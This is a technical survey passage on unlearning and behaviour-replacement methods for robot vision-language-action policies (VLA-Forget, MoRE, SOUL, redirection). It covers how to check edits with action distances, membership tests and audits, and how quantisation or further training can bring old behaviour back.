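VLA-Forget, from Ranjan and Polyzou, applies gradient ascent with several safeguards to each of the three parts of a VLA. It uses a forget set, a retain set and the boundary set of near neighbours described earlier.

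The method first selects which layers to change. For each layer it computes two gradients: g_f, the direction in which the error on the forget set rises fastest, and g_r, the same for the retain set. A layer in the visual encoder or the projector gets the score

score = (length of g_f / size of the layer's weights) × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose two layers have weights of size 10. In one, g_f has length 2 and cos θ is 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other, g_f has length 1 and cos θ is −0.5, which gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The method prefers the layer with the weaker gradient, because raising the forget error there tends to lower the retain error instead of raising it. For the language model, the score is simply the length of g_f divided by the length of g_r. The researchers usually edited two layers in the encoder, two in the projector and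 three or four in the language model.

Training then combines four losses:

| Loss | Data | What it measures | What training does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | Retain set | Error on the recorded actions, plus any departure from the old policy's probabilities | Reduces it |
| Feature | Retain and boundary sets | Change in the internal features of the encoder and projector | Reduces it |
| Forget | Forget set | Error on the recorded actions | Increases it |
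| Mismatch | Forget set | Departure from the old policy's probabilities | Increases it |

The mismatch loss is there to prevent shallow forgetting, in which the policy easily slips back into its old behaviour.

Reducing these losses can require opposite changes to the same weights. VLA-Forget handles this with PCGrad. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, PCGrad removes from one the part that opposes the other. For example, suppose reducing the retain loss requires a change of (1, 0) in two weights and forgetting requires (−1, 2). The −1 would cancel the retain change, so PCGrad turns the forgetting change into (0, 2). It adjusts each conflicting gradient in turn and adds the results.

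The edit has three stages. Each one trains adapters on the selected layers:

1. In the visual encoder, training weakens the visual features that trigger the unwanted behaviour, such as those of A's plates.
2. In the projector, it weakens the link between those features and the language model's representation of the task.
3. In the upper layers of the language model, it makes the unwanted movement itself less likely.

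During each stage, the software measures both forgetting and retention, and stops early if both meet preset thresholds. In the last stage, it can add another layer if the policy has not forgotten enough. Gradient ascent has no stopping point of its own, so the thresholds provide one. Without early stopping, task success fell from 78% to 66%.

### The results for VLA-Forget

The main tests used OpenVLA with data from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from real robots, and PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The researchers added a written instruction to PushT. They compared VLA-Forget with gradient ascent, NPO and two methods from image models, SSD and SalUn. SSD shrinks the weights that seem to matter most for the forget set, and SalUn updates only the weights that matter most for it.

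They report six measures:

- forget loss (FC) is the error in predicting the recorded actions of the forget set, and a higher value counts as better;
- retain score (RC) reflects how well the policy still predicts the retained actions, and higher is better;
- forget accuracy drop (FAD) is the fall in accuracy on the forget set, and a larger fall counts as better;
- retain accuracy drop (RAD) is the fall in accuracy on the retain set, and a smaller fall is better;
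- task success (TSR) is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes its task;
- safety violations (SVR) are the percentage of test attempts that include an unsafe or forbidden action.

In each cell, the first number is for Open X-Embodiment and the second for PushT.

| Method | FC | RC | FAD | RAD | TSR | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 / 82 | 83 / 86 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 68 / 55 | 17 / 15 |
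| SalUn | 89 / 89 | 88 / 88 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 71 / 60 | 12 / 11 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 / 94 | 60 / 50 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.50 | 40 / 22 | 5 / 3 |
| NPO | 90 / 92 | 88 / 90 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.23 / 0.15 | 74 / 65 | 8 / 7 |
| VLA-Forget | 93 / 95 | 91 / 94 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 78 / 69 | 5 / 4 |

Gradient ascent makes the policy forget the chosen data as thoroughly as VLA-Forget does, but the robot then completes only 40% of its tasks on Open X-Embodiment, compared with 78% after VLA-Forget. This fits the damage that Pathak and Krishna saw in their much smaller networks. NPO avoids most of the damage, and the robot completes 74% of its tasks. On a second model, π0-FAST, the completion rates are 38% for gradient ascent, 72% for NPO and 75% for VLA-Forget.

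The lead over NPO is small. Ranjan and Polyzou report averages over five random seeds, with a typical variation of one to three points, but they list only one seed in their settings and say there that the final paper should report five. Open X-Embodiment also consists of recordings, and they do not explain how the edited policies attempted tasks in it.

Editing all three parts of the model improved task success less than the method's design might suggest. Success was 74% with edits to the language model alone and 77% with edits to the projector as well. Also editing the visual encoder added one point, which is within the usual variation. Removing one of the safeguards, the retain-preservation term, made a larger difference, lowering success to 64%.

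The comparison includes neither the unedited policy nor a policy retrained without the forget set. Without the unedited policy, a reader can't tell how much the edit reduced success. The edit clearly did some harm, because even VLA-Forget's accuracy on the retained actions of Open X-Embodiment fell by 21 percentage points.

The lack of a retrained policy is more serious. Under FC and FAD, more forgetting is always better, a flaw they share with gradient ascent. An accuracy drop of 0.88 means that the edited policy predicts at most 12% of the forget set's actions correctly. A policy retrained without those recordings might do much better, because it would have learned similar movements from other data. The amount of forgetting also depends on the settings. From the lowest learning rate tested to the highest, FC rose from 87 to 96 and task success fell from 80% to 62%. Only a comparison with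 a retrained policy could show how much forgetting is right.

### Using these methods on a former owner

If B wants the robot to stop using the low cupboard, VLA-Forget's tests are reasonably close to the problem. Their forget sets were chosen subsets of the data, such as the examples with a particular instruction or object. An engineer could put recordings of the cupboard habit in the forget set and B's other tasks in the retain and boundary sets. The edit might still fail in a kitchen or over a longer task than those tested, and some of the old behaviour can return when the manufacturer compresses the weights to fit a smaller processor.

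Removing all of A's influence is a different task, and none of these experiments tested it on a VLA. A taught the robot many things, some of which other people also taught it, and ordinary training on B's nudges in the retain set would reinforce A's influence.

VLA-Forget's safeguards add to the problem. On retained data, they keep the new policy close to the old one, which A taught. If A's slow pace with plates has spread to the laundry, and the retain set includes laundry, the safeguards penalise the robot for speeding up. They therefore protect B's tasks from the edit, but also preserve any influence A has had on those tasks. An engineer could compare the new policy with the factory policy instead, but that would work against what B has taught.

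Ranjan and Polyzou keep the edit in adapters so that an operator can reverse it, which is sensible when testing a safety fix. But the original weights are unchanged, so switching off the adapters brings back everything A taught. An operator who wants a lasting edit would have to merge the adapters into the weights, then delete the separate adapters and every copy of the old policy.

Ranjan and Polyzou describe the method as approximate and do not claim certified erasure. They leave open whether it removes what the model has learned or mainly suppresses the behaviour. They also warn that repeated requests could gradually make the policy less reliable. That risk would matter in a shared home or a rental fleet, where one user after another may ask for removal.

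## Replacing a habit with another way of doing the task

Forgetting methods make an action less likely, but they don't specify what the robot should do instead. Suppose a robot has learned to hand over a knife from several people, some of whom held it out blade first. After an edit that makes the blade-first movement unlikely, the robot might turn the knife round, drop it, or stop with the blade half extended. If the engineer wants the robot to offer the handle, the edit has to train it to do so.

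Replacing a habit takes more information than making the robot forget it, because the engineer also needs examples of acceptable ways to do the task. The goal is for the robot to do the task the way B wants, not the way it would have if A had never taught it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated arm that picks up a can. They trained it on 240 demonstrations, 60 of them deliberately poor, and then tried 14 edits. Redirection, which trains the robot towards good actions from similar situations, recovered 12 to 33% of the success lost because of the poor demonstrations. NPO made the robot worse. None of the other methods improved the robot on average, even after the researchers had searched for better settings. The researchers developed redirection themselves, but the result is consistent with the damage that forgetting did in the earlier experiments.

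### How MoRE works

MoRE, short for "mode redirection", is the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2026. A mode is one way of doing a task, such as offering the knife blade first. The method starts from a policy that has learned several modes, and needs recordings labelled by mode. It then takes four steps:

1. Train a small classifier to recognise the mode from the policy's own computations. For a diffusion policy, the classifier receives the robot's observations and the movement that the policy proposes. For π0.5, it receives an average of the internal features that the vision-language part passes to the part that produces movements.
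2. Freeze the classifier and use it to train the policy. On recordings of unwanted modes, the software adjusts the policy's weights until its computations look to the classifier like those of an acceptable mode.
3. During the same training, keep imitating the recordings of acceptable modes, so that the robot does not lose the skill itself.
4. Delete the classifier and install the edited policy.

Steps 2 and 3 make this quantity small:

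loss = retain loss + γ × average of −log q

The retain loss is the policy's ordinary imitation loss on acceptable recordings. The number q is the total probability the classifier assigns to the acceptable modes, and γ sets the strength of the redirection.

Suppose the robot is starting to extend its arm, and the classifier gives the handle-first mode a probability q of 0.6. The redirection loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The push on the classifier's score for that mode is 1 − q, which is 0.4 here and only 0.01 when q reaches 0.99. The push therefore weakens as the policy approaches an acceptable mode, whereas gradient ascent pushes harder the further it goes. Because q is the total probability of all acceptable modes, an engineer can also allow several, for example by ruling out one of four routes and letting the robot choose among the other three.

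MoRE redirects the policy only when the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below one half. It never applies the ordinary imitation loss to unwanted recordings, because that would teach the habit again.

Training transfers what the classifier has learned into the policy's weights, a process called distillation. The robot then needs no extra software while it works, so it runs as fast as before. In the experiments, an edit took fewer than 500 training steps.

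The labelled recordings can be the original demonstrations or the robot's own attempts. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the success rate was 98.3% after an edit based on 96 demonstrations and 88.0% after one based on 100 of the robot's attempts. An engineer could therefore edit the household robot even after deleting A's recordings, as long as someone labelled the robot's own attempts.

However, those attempts have to include the acceptable mode. The unedited Push-T policy used each of its two modes about half the time. A household robot that takes plates to the low cupboard on 99 trips out of 100 would provide only one example of taking them to the shelf, so B would have to demonstrate that as well.

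### What the tests of MoRE found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated and four real tasks. In simulation, a diffusion policy pushed a T-shaped block from the left or right, pushed an object past either side of a wall, pushed an object between pillars along any of four routes, and steered a four-legged robot along a left or right route. The real tasks, done with a Franka arm, were putting down a knife, putting down a bottle, moving a block past an obstacle, and handing over a knife.

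The researchers compared MoRE with two other ways of changing a trained policy. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) adjusts the weights using sets of preferred and rejected recordings. DynaGuide leaves the weights unchanged and uses a second model to steer each movement while the robot works. The last row of the table gives results for a policy trained from scratch on acceptable recordings only. The researchers chose different modes in turn as the acceptable one, and the figures are success rates averaged over those modes.

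| Method | Push-T | Wall | Pillars | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 50.0% | 37.0% | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| CPL | 90.3% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 67.7% |
| DynaGuide | 49.7% | 70.0% | 34.3% | 50.3% |
| MoRE | 98.3% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| Retraining on acceptable recordings | 100.0% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 100.0% |

MoRE raised success by an average of 44 percentage points on the four simulated tasks, though the paper's abstract attributes this gain to all eight tasks. DynaGuide made the policy take more than eight times as long to choose its movements.

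On average, MoRE scored about four points below retraining, mostly because of the four-legged robot. Before the edit, that robot always reached its goal by one route or the other. Afterwards it did so in 84.7% of attempts, so the edit changed its choice of route but also made it somewhat worse at walking there.

In tests on the same robot, MoRE needed both losses. With the retain loss alone, the robot reached its goal every time but took the acceptable route in 49% of attempts. With redirection alone, it reached the goal in 53% of attempts, and by the acceptable route in 27%. Limiting redirection to moments before the robot had committed to one way of doing the task also helped. When the researchers instead redirected every moment of the unwanted recordings, success on the wall task fell from 80.7% to 72.7%.

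MoRE's edit was less complete on a VLA. When π0.5 had to use one particular route out of four between the pillars, it succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, compared with 80.5% after retraining. It finished the task by some route in 87.0% of attempts, so in 28% it finished by a route that the edit should have ruled out. When two or three routes were acceptable, MoRE came within about three percentage points of retraining.

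Results on the real tasks were similar. When two of three places for the bottle were acceptable, a diffusion policy's success rose from 50% to 100%, though with only ten attempts for each pair of places. The knife handover was the only real task that used a VLA. After an edit towards the handle-first mode, the robot offered the handle in only 12 of 20 handovers. It offered the blade in three and failed to complete the other five. Wang and colleagues say that MoRE is not a certified safety layer.

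*Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, a set of undated working notes published with edited versions of π0.5 for a knife-passing task, describes one way an edit to a VLA can go wrong. In one series of edits, the classifier's probability for the wanted mode rose to 0.998, but the policy's predicted movements shifted by at most 7% of the distance between the two modes. The notes suggest that the edit changed the internal features enough to raise the classifier's probability, while the part of the model that produces movements still turned those features into the old actions. These experiments were preliminary and the paper does not report them as results, but they are a good reason to judge an edit by running the robot instead of relying on the classifier used to train it.

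### Changing features inside a VLA

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) describes SOUL, a method that works on the policy's internal features. SOUL targets state hallucination, an error in how a policy keeps track of its surroundings, rather than a user's habit. For example, a robot closes its gripper without grasping the object, moves across the table and opens the gripper as if to put the object down.

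A VLA represents each patch of the camera image as a long list of numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret because one number may be involved in many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list into features, only a few of which can be active at once, and learns to reconstruct the original list from them. The one in SOUL has 4,096 features, and at most 100 can be active for any patch. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something more specific.

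To find the features that accompany hallucination, the researchers sorted the robot's attempts into successes without hallucination, failures with hallucination, and other failures. They averaged each feature's activation over each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and noted the highest value it reached during an attempt. Let S, H and F be the averages of these values for the three groups, in the order just given. The paper's score for choosing what to forget combines several comparisons, which add up to

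forget score = 2.5H − F − 1.5S

A feature that averages 0.9 in hallucinated failures, 0.3 in other failures and 0.1 in successes scores 2.25 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 1.8. If it averaged 0.8 in other failures instead, it would score only 1.3, because it would be active in failures generally. For retention, the score is S − (H + F)/2, which gives higher scores to features that are active mainly in successes. SOUL uses the five highest-scoring combinations of feature and region for each purpose.

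Training then adjusts LoRA adapters in the policy while the autoencoder stays fixed. On recordings of hallucinated failures, it reduces the squared activation of the features to be forgotten. On recordings of successes, it increases the activation of the features to be retained. This increase provides a replacement for the error, but only indirectly, because neither change specifies an action. Whether the robot moves differently depends on how the rest of the network uses those features.

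In the simulated tests, an arm picked up an object and put it somewhere else. OpenVLA ran in LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changes such as different lighting and backgrounds. π0.5 ran in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. In each cell, the first number is for OpenVLA and the second is for π0.5.

| Method | Attempts with hallucination | Successes without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 70.0% / 40.0% | 16.0% / 39.0% |
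| Gradient ascent | 84.0% / 60.0% | 0.0% / 3.8% |
| SOUL | 44.0% / 22.9% | 52.0% / 52.4% |

On a real Franka arm, over 50 attempts with the two models, successes without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points. The edit also did some damage, with the robots preserving an average of 89% of the task successes and hallucination-free steps they had achieved before it.

SOUL worked better when it restricted features to regions of the image. Across the two simulated settings, the full method's rate of success without hallucination was 52.2%, compared with 38.3% when the researchers averaged each feature over the whole image. The only rival method they tested was gradient ascent, so the results do not show whether SOUL is better than NPO or VLA-Forget.

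SOUL would be difficult to apply to A's habits because it finds its features by comparing failures with successes, and trips to the low cupboard and the high shelf both succeed. An engineer could compare the two kinds of trip instead, but the features that differ might represent the cupboard itself rather than the preference for it. Suppressing them could then leave the robot unable to put pans there. The researchers did not test the method on such preferences.

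### Where the habit branches off

Local replacement depends on finding a moment when the unwanted behaviour begins and good demonstrations show an alternative. In the cup experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the good and bad demonstrations both start by gripping and lifting the cup, then separate as the arm carries it towards the right or wrong place. Around that point, an engineer can look up what the good demonstrations did from almost the same position and train the policy to do the same. Once the arm is above the wrong place, the good demonstrations give little guidance. Only 8.6% of the frames in the bad demonstrations fell within the window where replacement was useful. Redirecting the policy in that window gave a success rate on real arms close to that of a retrained policy, though a membership test could still detect that the unwanted demonstrations had been used in training.

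A frame is suitable for this kind of edit if the situation still resembles one in the good demonstrations but the recorded action differs from the one taken there.

Before trying to edit the policy, the researchers tested whether another set of bad demonstrations met these conditions. They used a diffusion policy on a simulated version of Push-T. To 206 good recordings they added 80 mirror-image ones, in which the block is pushed towards the reflection of the real goal. Using the cup experiment as a guide, they decided in advance that at least 5% of the editable frames would have to qualify.

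The test found stretches of unusual action covering 15.7% of the editable frames, but in most of those frames the situation was unusual too. Only 3.65% of the editable frames combined an unusual action with a familiar situation, and stricter settings for detecting unusual actions reduced that share to 0.85% and then 0.19%. The researchers therefore did not attempt the edit. The mirrored recordings follow a different course almost throughout, so by the time an action looks wrong, the block and the pusher are already in positions that rarely occur in the good recordings.

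The result does not rule out redirection on Push-T, since MoRE did very well on a task with the same name. In MoRE's version, both modes push the block to the same goal, but the robot approaches from different sides. Redirection depends on how the good and bad recordings overlap. The 5% threshold is also a judgement based on one other task, and nobody ran the edit to test whether 3.65% would have been enough.

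Replacement is also unnecessary when the bad recordings have no consistent pattern. In another test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the faults were random errors that averaged to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning on good data worked better than redirection. If A's hand merely shook while steering the household robot, the recordings would contain no habit to redirect.

### The plates and the pace

The robot's habit of putting the plates in the wrong place is a good candidate for replacement, because A's and B's recordings differ only when the robot turns towards the cupboard or the shelf. If a trip lasts 20 seconds and the robot records 30 frames a second, a two-second turn takes up about 60 of the 600 frames, or 10%. The engineer can train the robot to copy B's turn, preferably from recordings in which B took over instead of nudging the robot.

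The route behind the sofa also has a branching point, where the robot leaves the table, and an edit there can send it straight across the room. But if the robot later goes behind the sofa to fetch a toy, it may follow the rest of A's route. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that their edit repairs behaviour only in situations close to those in the good data.

A's slow pace is harder to replace because almost every action in the trip needs to change, even though a slow robot passes through the same places as a fast one. MoRE's classifier could probably recognise the slow mode from the first proposed movement and would then give it a probability above one half nearly everywhere, so the method would have hardly any moments left to redirect.

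An engineer could remove that restriction and edit every frame, but this would amount to teaching the robot to move all over again, with examples of B's pace for plates, laundry and anything else it does. If A had also taught the robot to carry plates with its arm tucked in, the arm would be in an unfamiliar position throughout the trip, so hardly any frames would meet the second condition, much as in the mirrored version of Push-T.

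A manufacturer can make such changes easier by designing the policy to separate how the robot moves from which task it does. Apple's *MoMo* treats the manner of moving as a mode that the robot can reuse across tasks. Even when a task had been demonstrated in only one manner, the robot could perform that task in another on request, with little loss of task success. With a household robot designed this way, B might be able to ask it to do the laundry faster without having demonstrated that pace.

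## Checking that the behaviour and the influence are gone

After an edit, the household robot may put every plate on B's shelf and still differ from a robot that never learned from A. It might go back to the low cupboard when it starts from an unusual spot, or its policy might still predict A's recorded movements much better than the other robot's policy would. In their August 2026 study, Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether each edited policy acts like one retrained without the removed demonstrations, and whether a tester can still tell that its training included them.

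### The cup experiment

The main experiment is the cup experiment described earlier. The request covers the 30 demonstrations, out of 130, that teach a robot arm to let go at the wrong point, so that the cup topples.

The researchers trained three kinds of policy on the recordings: ACT, a diffusion policy, and π0.5, which they adapted with LoRA. ACT predicts the arm's next 50 movements at once, and the arm carries out 25 of them before ACT predicts again.

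For each kind, they trained one policy on all 130 demonstrations and, as the retrained reference, several on only the 100 good ones. They then edited the first policy in three ways: by redirecting it towards good actions where the good and bad paths separate, by gradient ascent on the 30 bad demonstrations, and by fine-tuning on the 100 good ones. Fine-tuning is the control, because if it does as well as a special unlearning method, extra training on good data is enough to explain the result.

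### Comparing actions with retrained policies

To answer the first question, the researchers measured how far each edited policy's actions were from those of the retrained policy. They compared this distance with a floor, the distance between the actions of independently retrained policies.

For ACT, the floor was 1.81 units at the point where the good and bad paths separate. The unedited policy was 3.99 units from the retrained one, and redirection reduced this to 3.45. It therefore closed

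(3.99 − 3.45) / (3.99 − 1.81) = 25%

of the gap. Fine-tuning hardly changed the distance (3.92), and 400 steps of gradient ascent doubled it to 7.97.

The 25% covers only the 25 movements the arm carries out. Including all 50 planned movements raises it to 75%, because the unedited policy's plans go wrong mostly in their later part. An operator who reports such a percentage has to say which movements it includes. Redirection did not reach the floor by either count.

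Prediction error is a poor substitute for this comparison. On the diffusion policy, 200 steps of gradient ascent closed 32 times as much of the gap in prediction error as fine-tuning did, but did not measurably change the policy's actions.

### Testing for membership

Answering the second question requires a membership test. A policy usually predicts the demonstrations it trained on better than similar ones it did not train on. The researchers measured the policy's average error on each of the 30 removed demonstrations, and on ten others that show the same wrong movement but were not used in training.

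Two measures summarise the result. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), which is based on ranking the demonstrations by error. It is the probability that the policy has a lower error on a randomly chosen removed demonstration than on a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 1 means that the errors separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second measure uses the absolute level of error. It is the policy's average error on the removed demonstrations divided by the retrained policies' error on the same demonstrations.

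A small example with two demonstrations in each group shows why both are necessary.

| Policy | Errors on removed demonstrations | Errors on unused demonstrations | AUC | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 4 and 7 | 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unedited | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Edited too far | 8 and 14 | 10 and 12 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

For the retrained policy, the removed demonstration with an error of 4 has a lower error than both unused demonstrations, and the one with an error of 7 has a lower error than neither. The removed demonstration therefore has the lower error in two of the four pairs. The last policy has the same AUC because doubling every error leaves their order unchanged. But its errors on the removed demonstrations are twice as large as those of a policy that never saw them. A tester who checks the size of the errors can tell that somebody has edited the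 policy, although this alone does not show that it still contains the old information.

Here are the results for ACT.

| Policy | AUC | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.639 | 1.00 |
| Unedited | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirected | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 0.533 | 1.83 |

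The retrained policies averaged 0.639, rather than the 0.5 expected of policies that never saw any of these demonstrations, because the groups are small. When the researchers regrouped the demonstrations at random, scores from 0.24 to 0.76 were within the normal range. They therefore compare each edited policy with 0.639 rather than 0.5.

The absolute level shows that the edit went past the target somewhere between 200 and 300 steps of ascent, although the policy looks clean at 300 steps by its AUC. Between those steps, the policy's actions kept moving farther from the retrained policy's.

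Always stopping at 200 steps would not fix this. The experiment was repeated with two more ACT policies that differed only in their random seeds. After the full ascent, one had an absolute level of 0.91, close to the retrained policies', but an AUC of 0.913. Its average error on the removed demonstrations was about right, but its error on the unused ones was usually higher, so a tester could easily tell the groups apart. The same edit can fail the ranking check on one robot and the absolute-level check on another.

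A policy can also pass a membership test because it has stopped working. In the simulated can-lifting task described earlier, one of the 14 edits brought the AUC within 0.008 of the retrained level, but the robot then did worse than before the edit and hardly ever succeeded.

### Results on the robot arm

The researchers ran ACT and π0.5 on a real robot arm. They tested each policy in 20 trials, using the same 20 starting positions for the cup. They then scored videos of the trials without knowing which policy they were watching, and these scores matched those recorded during the trials in 199 of 200 cases.

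| Policy | Successes with ACT | Successes with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Redirected | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Unedited | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With ACT, redirection repaired most of the damage, and fine-tuning for the same number of steps repaired much less. But the redirected policy that succeeded 18 times is the one with an AUC of 1.000 in the table above, so someone with access to its errors could still separate all 30 bad demonstrations from the unused ones, even though anyone watching the arm would think the bad demonstrations no longer affected it.

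With π0.5, fine-tuning on good data was enough to restore the task. The unlearning methods had no advantage over it, and all three edited policies still had an AUC of 1.000. Fine-tuning moved the policy's predicted actions only 4.6% of the way towards the retrained policy's, so a robot can recover nearly all its success without becoming much more like the retrained policy.

The arm's movements help explain this. On average, the retrained π0.5 released the cup with the arm's base turned to 15.1 degrees, and the unedited one released it at 11.3. Fine-tuning moved the release to 13.8 degrees, which was evidently close enough to keep the cup upright. The grasp did not recover. The base angle at the moment of grasping varied by 0.8 degrees for the retrained policy and by 5.8 to 8.8 degrees for the three edited ones, much as it had before the edits. Success depended on the release, so the success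 count did not reflect this difference.

Twenty trials support only rough conclusions. The researchers' 95% intervals for the true success rate run from 70% to 97% for 18 successes, and from 84% upwards for 20. Their statistical test found no difference between the redirected and retrained ACT policies, but it could easily have missed one. They also tested one policy after another instead of mixing the trials, so a gradual change in the equipment could have favoured some policies. They have published a plan for a larger experiment that mixes the order.

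### Why the repaired policy still shows traces

Redirection edits only the 8.6% of frames around the point where the paths separate. The membership test averages over the whole demonstration, and the policy has also learned the details of the grip, the lift and the arm's return.

Suppose one of A's plate demonstrations has 600 frames. The unedited robot has an error of 1 on each frame, and a retrained robot has an error of 5. An edit to the 60 frames in which the robot turns towards the cupboard raises the error there to exactly 5. The average over the demonstration is then

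(60 × 5 + 540 × 1) / 600 = 1.4

which is still far below 5. A tester can easily recognise the demonstration, even though the edit to the turn is perfect.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they measured each part of the movement separately. The table gives the absolute level for ACT, and a level of 1 matches the retrained policies.

| Part of the bad demonstrations | Share of frames | Unedited | Redirected |
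|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paths separate | 46.6% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Where they separate | 8.6% | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Just after | 7.8% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The rest | 37.0% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The edit repairs the behaviour where it applies, but it has little effect on the end of the movement. A second membership test led to the same conclusion, still identifying all 30 removed demonstrations as training data after redirection. This test compares the error on each demonstration with the errors of five retrained policies on the same demonstration, so a demonstration that is difficult for every policy does not count as evidence.

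These traces may not matter to B, who wants the plates on the shelf, but for A they are evidence that the policy still depends on recordings A asked the operator to remove. A wider edit might reduce the traces, but gradient ascent, which covers whole demonstrations, damaged the arm's behaviour.

### One test for both questions

An operator who checks several measurements separately may report only the best one. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore combine three for ACT: the action distance where the paths separate, how far the absolute level is from 1, and how far the AUC is from 0.639.

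They retrained the policy 19 times on the same 100 good demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The retrained policies differ a little on each measurement, and this spread provides the scale. A policy's score is its largest deviation on any of the three. The researchers then calculate

p = (1 + number of retrained policies at least as unusual as the edited one) / (19 + 1)

With 19 retrained policies, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when none of them is as unusual as the edited policy. This just reaches the usual threshold for rejecting a claim. With five retrained policies, the minimum would be 1/6, too high to reject any claim at that threshold. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 retrained policies.

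Every edited ACT policy in the audit had a p of 0.05, and none came close to passing. The retrained policies scored between 0.4 and 3.3, and the redirected ones scored 16 and 18. The unedited policy scored 31, the fine-tuned one 33, and the two longest ascent runs 57.

Suppose instead that five of the 19 retrained policies had been at least as unusual as an edited one. Then p would be 6/20, or 0.3, and the test would not reject the claim that the edit had worked. The audit can refute a claim of deletion but never confirm it, because a pass only means that it found no difference in three measurements. Another membership test or another part of the movement might still reveal one.

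A clean result on a membership test can mean very little. Pathak and Krishna tested whether a policy fits a user's logged corrections better than fresh corrections from the same user. In Delivery2D, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance, for every policy, including the deployed robot's, which had trained on those corrections. On Arm3, it was also 0.49 to 0.51 when users took over.

The membership test found a weak signal only when users nudged the arm. The AUC for the removed user was 0.59 in the deployed policy and fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 after retraining or replay. For the harmful user H, it was 0.55 in the deployed policy and remained 0.55 after two more rounds of training without H. Replay had not reached the rerun reference in these experiments, so the test did not detect some of the removed user's influence that was still in the policy.

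One likely reason the signals are weak is that the users are programs. They correct the robot so consistently that their new corrections look almost the same as their old ones, so the policy fits both equally well. Real people vary more, which may make their recordings easier to recognise. An operator should first run a membership test on the unedited policy. If the test detects nothing there, its result on the edited policy cannot support any claim.

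### Ways for a habit to return

#### New starting positions

The unedited π0.5 succeeded in two of its 20 trials, with the cup in two particular positions. Its weights were the same as in the 18 failures, so a tester who used only those two positions would have missed a fault that appeared everywhere else.

The same could happen with an edited robot, since redirection works only close to the situations in the good data. If the household robot starts every trial beside the dishwasher, the results are little evidence of what it does when B calls it from the hall. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that no measurement on recorded data predicted how the fault would appear when the arm was running, so testing new positions requires real trials.

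#### Further training

A household robot keeps learning after the edit, and later training can strengthen what remains of a habit. A's corrections can cause this if they stay in the replay buffer. B's older nudges can too, because they contain movements that A had shaped, and each new round of training may reuse them.

Pathak and Krishna tested continued training on unedited robots. When the remaining users nudged the robot but noticed only 40% of what they disliked, after four rounds it still used H's gap on about 6 percentage points more trips than a robot that had never encountered H. When the users paid full attention, the habit was gone after two rounds. A busy household may therefore take longer to correct a habit than an attentive tester.

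Neither Li, Zhang and colleagues nor Ranjan and Polyzou report training an edited robot policy on new, harmless tasks to see whether the old behaviour returns. Work on language models gives some reason to expect that it would. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a growing number of studies have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge through simple processing or light attacks on the edited model.

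#### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory and runs faster. A manufacturer may need to quantise a large policy to fit it onto a robot's processor. Quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest of a few allowed values, and this rounding can undo an edit.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a common rule for the spacing between allowed values:

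step = largest weight in the block / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.7 / 127 = 0.0055 with 8 bits. Suppose an edit changes one weight from 0.52 to 0.47. With 4 bits, both round to 0.5 and the edit to that weight disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 0.518 and 0.468, so the edit survives.

*QUAIL* (2026) describes how, when rounding erases the changes to many weights, the compressed edited model becomes almost the same as the compressed original and the forgotten knowledge returns. Small changes to the weights are less likely to damage a robot's other skills, but more likely to be erased by rounding.

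Quantisation can bring back much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove from a language model. In tests on news articles by Wang, Deng and colleagues, models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose after unlearning, and about 54% after 4-bit quantisation. They explain that many methods find weights where the forgetting holds only within a narrow range, and rounding pushes the model out of that range. Newer methods can do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit storage made the models somewhat worse in general.

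Ranjan and Polyzou tested quantisation on OpenVLA, using the recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Each table cell lists the results at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. A fall in forget loss means the policy has become better again at predicting the actions it should have forgotten.

| Method | Forget loss | Attempts with a safety violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 / 76 / 72 | 17 / 19 / 23 |
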